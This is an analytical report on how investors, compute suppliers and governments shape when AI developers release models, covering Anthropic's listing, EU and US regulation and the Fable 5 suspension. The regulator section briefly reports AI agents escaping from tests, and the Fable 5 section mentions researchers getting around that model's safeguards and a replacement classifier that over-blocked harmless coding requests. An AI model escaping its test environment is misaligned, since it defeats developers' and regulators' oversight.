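Developers need money for computing as much as they need researchers. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The investors and business partners who supply this money might influence a release through votes, board seats, conditions on their funding, or computing contracts. Managers might also act on their guesses about what future investors will want.

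Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its finances, ownership and risks. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### Votes and board seats

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes several classes of share. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares get one vote per share, but they can't outvote the founders or the Trust. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote except where the law requires one.

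Outside investors therefore have almost no formal power over Anthropic's releases. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in running the company. That fairly describes their votes, but they can also sell, which lowers the value of founders' and staff's shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors pressed for a decision they had no vote on.

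Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must consider shareholders' financial interests even on safety issues. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have to balance those interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could defend either an early launch or a delay as a fair balance, so the duty doesn't help outsiders predict what they will do.

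### When shareholders vote on a proposal

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote, such as a request for a report on AI's risks. Comparing all the companies where such proposals pass with all those where they fail would be misleading, because the companies probably differed before the vote. For example, if shareholders overwhelmingly want more safety reporting, the managers they elected may want it too.

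Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012) avoided this problem by comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. A company where a proposal got 50.5 per cent of the votes is probably much like one where it got 49.5 per cent, so the vote itself is the likeliest cause of any later difference between them. For AI developers, the outcome might be the number of days they spend testing a model before launch:

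effect of passing = average outcome just above 50% − average outcome just below 50%

This design needs many close votes, and at several developers a close vote can happen only if the founders allow it. At Meta, a proposal that Mark Zuckerberg opposes can't get much more than 40 per cent, and founders also control the votes at Alphabet and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so they could have close votes. But American shareholder proposals are usually advisory, and one that passes has an effect only if it persuades managers or makes them fear for their jobs. The design also can't measure the effect of a proposal whose support rises from 10 to 35 per cent, which might worry managers a good deal.

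Where founders control the votes, the published result hides what everyone else wanted. If the founders vote against a proposal, we can estimate the rest of the support:

support among other shareholders = share of votes in favour ÷ (1 − founders' share of votes cast)

Suppose a shareholder proposal at a company like Meta gets 15 per cent of the vote, and the founder casts 60 per cent of the votes, all against it. Support among the other shareholders is then 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. If the others leave a fifth of their votes unused, the founder's share of the votes cast rises to 65 per cent, and estimated support among the others who voted rises to 43 per cent. The published figure needs much less correction at Microsoft and Amazon. At either kind of company, the figure measures what shareholders want, and managers may ignore it.

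### Conditions attached to funding

An investor can also promise money on condition that a company does something. In 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The condition gave OpenAI's managers a strong reason to hurry, but they already wanted a structure that made raising money easier, and they needed consent from two attorneys general, which SoftBank could not provide. The condition concerned how OpenAI was organised, so any effect on releases was indirect.

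Lenders gain power when a borrower runs short of money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could increase the risk of defaults under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Managers who feared a default might launch a model earlier even if no lender asked them to.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor who now runs a competitor, sued to reverse the company's restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich executives and investors. Musk said he would appeal. In July, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud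 Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

Trials can make internal messages public, but lawyers choose exhibits to prove their claims. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves, so his lawyers had more reason to look for messages about money than for messages about safety tests. Counting how often the exhibits mention each subject could therefore exaggerate how much OpenAI's managers thought about money. A more useful exhibit would be a request from Microsoft for a launch date, together with OpenAI's schedule from before the request.

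### Contracts for computing power

Anthropic has to book much of its computing power years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) lists the main contracts. Several of the suppliers have other ties to Anthropic as well:

| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out of it? | Other ties to Anthropic |
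|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Mostly not; it pays whether or not it uses the capacity | Shareholder, reseller, competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Mostly not | Shareholder, reseller, competitor |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mostly not | Shareholder, competitor |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes; from early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice | Competitor |

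Published totals vary because they include different contracts. Yeni Şafak reports at least $417 billion since late 2025, and says that including cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double the figure. A New York Times tally reached $807 billion, some of it conditional. A researcher measuring the pressure on managers should look first at payments due soon. Of the $895 billion in the amended prospectus, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months.

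It is tempting to think that a company with such bills has to keep launching models. But Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether it launches or not, so they aren't a cost of delay. The contracts make a delay more expensive in a different way, by removing a saving:

cost of delay = lost revenue − computing costs avoided

Suppose a month's delay would lose a company $3 billion in revenue and save it $1 billion in computing costs. The delay would then cost $2 billion. If the company has to pay for the computers anyway, the delay would cost $3 billion, or somewhat less if the idle machines can serve existing customers or run safety research.

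Fixed payments are more dangerous if the company might run out of cash. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, so its income could fall quickly while its bills stayed the same. This danger looks remote for now, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November. It has less room in the longer run. Spread evenly over ten years, $895 billion would be about $90 billion a year, and revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic can probably afford to delay a model by several weeks, but its revenue has to keep growing to cover those payments.

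Suppliers could also use the contracts to influence a developer directly. Anthropic warns that cloud companies might favour their own AI models when they allocate computing power or decide which products to promote. Musk, who controls SpaceX, could threaten to cancel its contract with Anthropic in 2027. Anthropic's managers know this, so he might not have to make the threat. Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because it would be harder for one supplier to impose terms that the others didn't want.

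Big customers have similar leverage, though at Anthropic it is shrinking. Two customers provided a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Its five largest customers' share of revenue fell from about 36 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 21 per cent in the third, even though each was spending more than ever.

### Investors who have not bought yet

A company that plans to list must also consider how people who don't yet own its shares will react. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options. If managers had expected an uncertain launch schedule to lower that price by 1 per cent, they would have expected existing holders, including founders and many employees, to lose $15 billion, nearly as much as the company's revenue for a quarter. The company would also have raised about $0.8 billion less from the sale.

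Future investors' influence may leave no messages for a researcher to find. These investors don't know about the choice, so they can't write to anyone about it, and managers needn't discuss it with each other because they all know the company is about to list. The best evidence would be indirect, such as a launch schedule that changed soon after managers set a listing date, or a banker's estimate of how a delay would affect the share price.

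Future investors could make managers hastier or more careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's duty to balance profit with the public benefit. Managers who believed this might play down the company's willingness to sacrifice profit. But a scandal just before a listing would also deter buyers, which may be one reason OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode.

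Timing alone can be misleading evidence of investors' influence. On 4 June 2026, three days after it filed for its listing, Anthropic published a report in favour of keeping the option to slow down AI development. It would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic had already made its commitments depend on competitors in February, when it dropped its general pledge to pause, so the June filing can't have caused that change, even though the condition might look like reassurance for investors. Managers may, however, already have been thinking about a listing in February.

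### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company also warns that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so releasing a model late could be expensive.

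Anthropic also disclosed a case where enforcing its own rules costs it money. It estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. But a careful company would also need some time to avoid blocking innocent customers. Comparing how long Anthropic takes to investigate large and small accounts would help show whether revenue affects enforcement.

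These warnings are weak evidence of what managers intend, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic can delay a model with less fear that shareholders will claim it misled them if it has already told investors that safety work might reduce revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees another motive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's expectations about how investors would react affected the filing, but may not have affected the company's behavior.

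On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares had already been sold at a price set the night before, so the promise cost Anthropic nothing to make. But it does make a rushed launch more embarrassing, and it gives shareholders who bought later little reason to complain that they weren't warned about delays.

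### What share prices can show

Researchers can measure what investors think of a delay with an event study. They take the share's return on the day of the news and subtract the return they would have expected on an ordinary day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the share rises 8 per cent on a day when the market rises 2 per cent, the abnormal return is 5 per cent.

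Anthropic's shares rose 8 per cent after it announced its latest delay on 30 November. They had traded on only six days before that, far too few to estimate β. They had also moved even more without any such announcement, falling about 13 per cent on their first day, from $111.50 at the opening to just above $97 at the close. American share indexes reached seven-month lows that day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so the market may explain some of the fall. Most of the earlier investors could not yet sell all their shares, so the price depended heavily on new buyers' opinions.

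Even a precise estimate would show only how investors viewed the delay compared with what they had expected. They might have welcomed it without influencing the decision. The average reaction could also be small even if investors have strong influence. If managers announce only delays they expect investors to tolerate, share prices will barely fall after any of them, although investors' preferences may have prevented every longer delay.

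### Do capital commitments override safety rules?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital behind AI developers "bets on speed" and will not let them slow down. The size of the commitments does give managers a reason to hurry. But developers have slowed down anyway. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic disclosed in October, while it was trying to sell its shares, that it had held up the training of a new model for more than a month. It announced a delay in November, after the sale. (The two announcements may concern the same model, so a researcher should check before counting them as separate delays.)

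The October disclosure is weaker evidence than the November delay, which Anthropic linked to safety work more generally. In the October case, Anthropic had used the time to improve its protections against theft of its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. Investors would want that protection even if they cared only about money.

A more modest version of the argument, that commitments limit how long a delay can last, fits these cases better. The known delays at Anthropic lasted weeks, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out any broader slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. But customers could be the reason instead of investors. If they quickly switch to whichever company has the newest model, managers will avoid long delays even when every investor is patient. To show that investors are the reason, we would need evidence that managers would have waited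 longer if investors had accepted lower growth.

There is less evidence of investors urging caution. In the clearest report, investors questioned adult mode because they were worried about a scandal. Investors may be less careful about catastrophes, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic admits in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

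Suppose launching a model would earn $5 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the launch is a bad idea for society. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion and they would come out $3.5 billion ahead on average. Such investors would oppose a product that embarrassed the company but still favour a launch that put other people in serious danger.

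Comparing developers would be one way to test the argument about capital. If financial commitments make developers rush, the ones with the largest payments due soon, relative to their cash, should delay their models least when safety tests go badly. Google would be a useful comparison because it can pay for its computers out of advertising revenue. But there are only a handful of large developers, and they differ in many other ways, so the comparison could do little more than rule out a very strong effect.

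## Do regulators and governments change what is released, and when?

Governments, unlike investors or suppliers, can make a release illegal. They can also investigate a developer, ask informally for changes, or bargain with it as a customer. An informal request requires no law, but managers will take it more seriously if the officials making it could also fine the company or cancel its contracts.

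### What three laws let authorities demand

| Law | What a developer must do | What the authority can do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Demand information, evaluate the model, require fixes, restrict or recall it, impose fines | Requests for information |
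| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | No publicly reported penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None yet |

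The two state laws apply in full only to large developers. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before launching a model. New York's legislature originally wanted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor brought the law closer to California's.

Under SB 53, a developer can be sued for breaking promises in its own framework that were once voluntary, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

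The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers but has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests were about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

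In November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests, and which incidents had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) had already described an investigation of the two companies. But Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and that investigations were also possible, which suggests the Office had not yet opened a formal one.

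Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Act applies once the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept this reading, the Office could penalise careless testing before launch.

Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The same article gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. There is no public sign that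 the Office has delayed a launch, but developers may have changed their plans because they expected it to object.

### Comparing the same product in two places

Because the same product meets different rules in different countries, researchers can compare its launch dates. Suppose that before the EU adopts a rule, AI products reach Europe 10 days after the United States on average. Afterwards the lag is 60 days for products the rule covers and 25 days for other products. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first:

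effect = (60 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 35 days

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 50 days to the rule. The other products suggest that 15 of those days would have occurred without it, perhaps because developers had become busier.

The method assumes that, without the rule, both lags would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the lags moved together in earlier years. Several things could break the assumption:

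- **Translation.** If the covered products are mostly chatbots that now need more languages, and translation alone adds 20 days to their lag, the rule's effect is only 15 days.
- **Capacity.** A developer that is short of chips may launch first in its largest market. This distorts the estimate if the covered products need more computing power than the others.
- **Bargaining.** A company may hold a product back to show lawmakers what their rule costs. The rule still causes the delay, but the estimate then includes lobbying as well as the time needed to comply.

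Companies can put pressure on lawmakers. In May 2023, for example, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

The comparison also misses two kinds of influence. If a developer changes a product worldwide to satisfy the EU, the lag may stay at zero even though the rule had a large effect. A product that never reaches Europe has no lag to measure, so leaving it out makes the rule look less obstructive than it was.

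### Late launches in the EU

| Product | First launch | EU launch | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | It had consulted privacy regulators |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Europe's regulatory system was complex |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images | 25 September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | European regulation was unpredictable |
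| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act created uncertainty |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | It was trying to launch in Europe but had no date |

All these launches came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The disputes developers identified were mostly about privacy and competition law, so a researcher would have to show that companies were preparing for the AI Act before attributing these delays to it.

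The best evidence that a regulator changed a release date is Google's postponement of Bard in the EU. Google had planned to launch it there in June 2023, but postponed after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received the privacy assessment it needed. The evidence is weaker for Sora, which OpenAI held back in both the EU and Britain. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, so it cannot explain the delay there, though privacy law might, since Britain's is similar to the EU's. OpenAI may also have lacked the capacity to serve more countries, because demand on launch day was so high that it had to stop new sign-ups.

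Apple Intelligence's European launch comes closest to having a control group, because the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, imposes special duties on the iPhone's operating system but not on the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024 if they set it to American English, but iPhone users had to wait another 154 days. Translation can't explain the difference, because Apple could have offered the English version on both devices. If Apple would otherwise have launched on both at once, the law caused the whole delay.

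Apple may not have needed all 154 days to comply. It was then arguing with the Commission over how far it had to open its devices to competitors, and the delay supported its case that the law hurt consumers. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision as an admission that the feature would restrict competition.

No published study appears to have applied difference-in-differences to a broad set of AI launches. Such a study would need to include products that launched without delay, since the press mostly reports delayed launches.

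### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the authority listed its conditions for restoring the service, including better information about data use, a way to object to training on personal data, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of these conditions to restore the service on 28 April.

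OpenAI had been serving Italy without these measures and withdrew only there, so it is very unlikely that it would have withdrawn without the order. It is less certain that the order caused the changes OpenAI then made, because a leak had exposed some users' data ten days earlier and given it a separate reason to improve privacy. On 25 April, OpenAI also let users worldwide turn off their chat history. If Italy prompted that change, comparing Italian and American users would not show the effect, because both groups got the new setting.

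### Grok's image editing

The dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok involved many authorities at once. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. These were the main steps that followed in January 2026:

- **2–8 January:** India orders X to act. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demands an explanation, and the European Commission tells X to preserve documents.
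- **9 January:** X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app remains less restricted.
- **10–12 January:** Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general announces an investigation. X says that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also says that it will block the generation of such images wherever they are illegal.
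- **26 January:** The Commission opens a formal investigation.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised further safeguards.

The authorities together probably influenced X, but we can't tell from the order of events which one mattered most. The Commission's formal investigation came too late to cause the January changes, though X may have expected it. Public disgust, lawsuits and worried advertisers could also have led X to restrict editing worldwide.

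The country-by-country block is better evidence of legal influence because it followed national laws, whereas embarrassment or a change of heart would have given X reason to ban these images everywhere. But journalists' tests in the following weeks still produced sexualised images, so a researcher should record what the tool did as well as what X promised.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real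 time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic objected to the order but complied, and we know of no other reason it would have withdrawn a model it had just launched, so the government influenced the decision. But the order covered only foreigners. Americans also lost access because Anthropic had no way to tell them from foreigners, and officials may not have wanted that.

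The officials' reasons are harder to work out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. Amazon is a shareholder, supplier and competitor of Anthropic, so a business partner may have affected a release through the government, though nothing published shows that Amazon wanted a ban.

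A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved it. If so, a researcher who coded "the government" as a single group would record it as both supporting and opposing the release within a week. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Any officials who approved the launch may therefore have had no say in the order.

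The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. Export-control experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access, which is how people normally use AI models. Anthropic could have gone to court, but the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Officials can therefore stop a release even when their authority is doubtful, if challenging them is risky enough.

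The government probably changed Fable 5's safeguards too. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had described the technique as routine defensive work, so without the order it probably would not have annoyed its customers by blocking it. Users complained after the model returned, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

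Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. When he announced that he was withdrawing them, he cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new safeguards may therefore have persuaded him. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked the government to lift the restrictions, and some European lawmakers were calling them a "kill switch".

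### Asking OpenAI to wait

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a domestic developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model broadly on 9 July.

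OpenAI wrote that it had started with a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman gave his staff the same reason, according to The Information. A company might blame officials for a delay it wanted anyway. Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners in April, apparently without any such request, so OpenAI could have chosen to be cautious too. But OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this process to become the long-term default, which makes its explanation more believable because complaining about the government carried some risk.

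OpenAI called the step voluntary. But Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. The department had also just shut down a competitor's model.

The Commerce Department approved the wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports. Outsiders can therefore measure how long the government delayed the release, about two weeks, but not its effect on the safeguards.

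Later cases may be harder to study. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules for new models, but the resulting rules stayed private. Unless researchers know what officials asked for, they can't compare it with what the companies did.

### The Pentagon as a customer

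Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had tried to change Anthropic's rules as a buyer. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either barred use, that the law already set limits, and that a supplier should not make military decisions. Amodei answered that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible under outdated laws, and that models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons by themselves.

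After Anthropic refused to drop the limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the label to February, while New York Times reporters Frenkel and Swanson date it to March, probably because a formal notice followed the announcement by several days.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept similar limits by writing existing laws into the contract and retaining control over its technical safeguards. Critics replied that the department could interpret those laws loosely. A few days later, the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans and excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency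 unless they signed a new agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The department did not get Anthropic to change its terms, even with a threat that went far beyond the contract. It did better with OpenAI, though we don't know what terms OpenAI would have offered if the department had asked for less. The amendments moved OpenAI's contract closer to what critics wanted, after some users switched to Claude and employees at several companies protested. The department accepted the amendments quickly, perhaps because it cared less about surveillance itself than about who would decide what was allowed.

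Reuters called the blacklisting retaliation, and the Fable 5 order could have been retaliation too. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against that, since OpenAI had satisfied the Pentagon and still had to limit its model. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic got an order after releasing its model. Officials may have had a real security concern and still treated Anthropic more harshly because they disliked it.

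### Has the White House accord changed anything?

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, create internal teams to check those controls, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Baker Botts also describes the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies, which has more legal force because the commission can compel executives to testify.

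There is no public evidence that the accord has altered a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so the signing can't have caused that decision, though earlier talks might have contributed. Reports of the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November do not link it to the accord.

The accord may first affect how the companies organise their safety work. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They set 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards and said they would aim to hold the board reviews by then. They will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

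Even if the signatories meet every deadline, the government may not have caused the changes. Before signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators. Researchers could compare the signatories with Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, but companies that already planned audits were probably more willing to sign.

The companies may also have shaped what the government asked for. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed American and European policy experts about industry's influence on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured the policy, or turned it to private benefit at the public's expense.

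In 2026, Anthropic said it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's June executive order, which set up voluntary government testing before release. When a developer later agrees to such testing, a researcher who attributes that decision to the government alone will miss the developer's part in designing the request.

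## What can be known when deliberation leaves no record?

Someone with access to the right messages could answer most of the questions these cases leave open, such as who first proposed dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause, or when investors complained about adult mode. Some of those messages probably exist but are secret, and a court or an auditor may be able to obtain them. People have deleted others, and some were never written.

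### How reasoning goes missing

| What happens | Example | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Managers decide orally | Lutnick's phone call to Altman before the release of GPT-5.6 | Calendars, phone logs, participants' memories |
| Messages delete themselves | Google's internal chats | Emails on the same subject, other people's copies |
| Lawyers run the inquiry | The review of Altman's dismissal | The underlying facts, which legal privilege does not protect |
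| Agreements keep people quiet | OpenAI's exit agreements, until 2024 | Testimony that a court orders |
| Managers explain themselves afterwards | OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, which conflicts with employees' accounts | Messages and drafts from before the decision |

American courts have documented deleted messages at Google in detail. One-to-one messages in its chat system disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who heard Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store, found that Google had let employees decide which chats to preserve, despite its legal duty to keep evidence. He concluded that the company intended to "subvert the discovery process", in which each side must hand over relevant documents. He told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

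Two other judges have since criticised Google. Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". In 2025 Leonie Brinkema, who heard the case on its advertising technology, objected to its misuse of legal privilege and its lost chats. Neither judge penalised Google for this, because each had enough other evidence to rule against it.

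These were competition cases, and Google changed its chat settings in 2023 for employees with a duty to preserve evidence. But employees who have learned not to write about market share are probably careful when writing about safety too. Staff may also use disappearing messages for innocent reasons, such as protecting company secrets from hackers.

### The review of OpenAI's board crisis

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The summary attributes the dismissal to a "loss of trust" between the directors and Altman but does not explain what he had done to cause it.

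Accounts differ on whether a full report exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI had not published. According to reporting from 2026, they never wrote one. OpenAI's summary fits the later account slightly better, since it mentions several briefings for a board committee but no written report. If the lawyers gave their conclusions only orally, directors who joined later cannot read them either.

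One reason boards favour investigations by law firms is that attorney-client privilege protects the problems they identify from disclosure, according to lawyer Jason de Bretteville in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Employees may be franker with a lawyer if their answers stay out of court, but privilege also leaves outsiders dependent on what the client chooses to publish.

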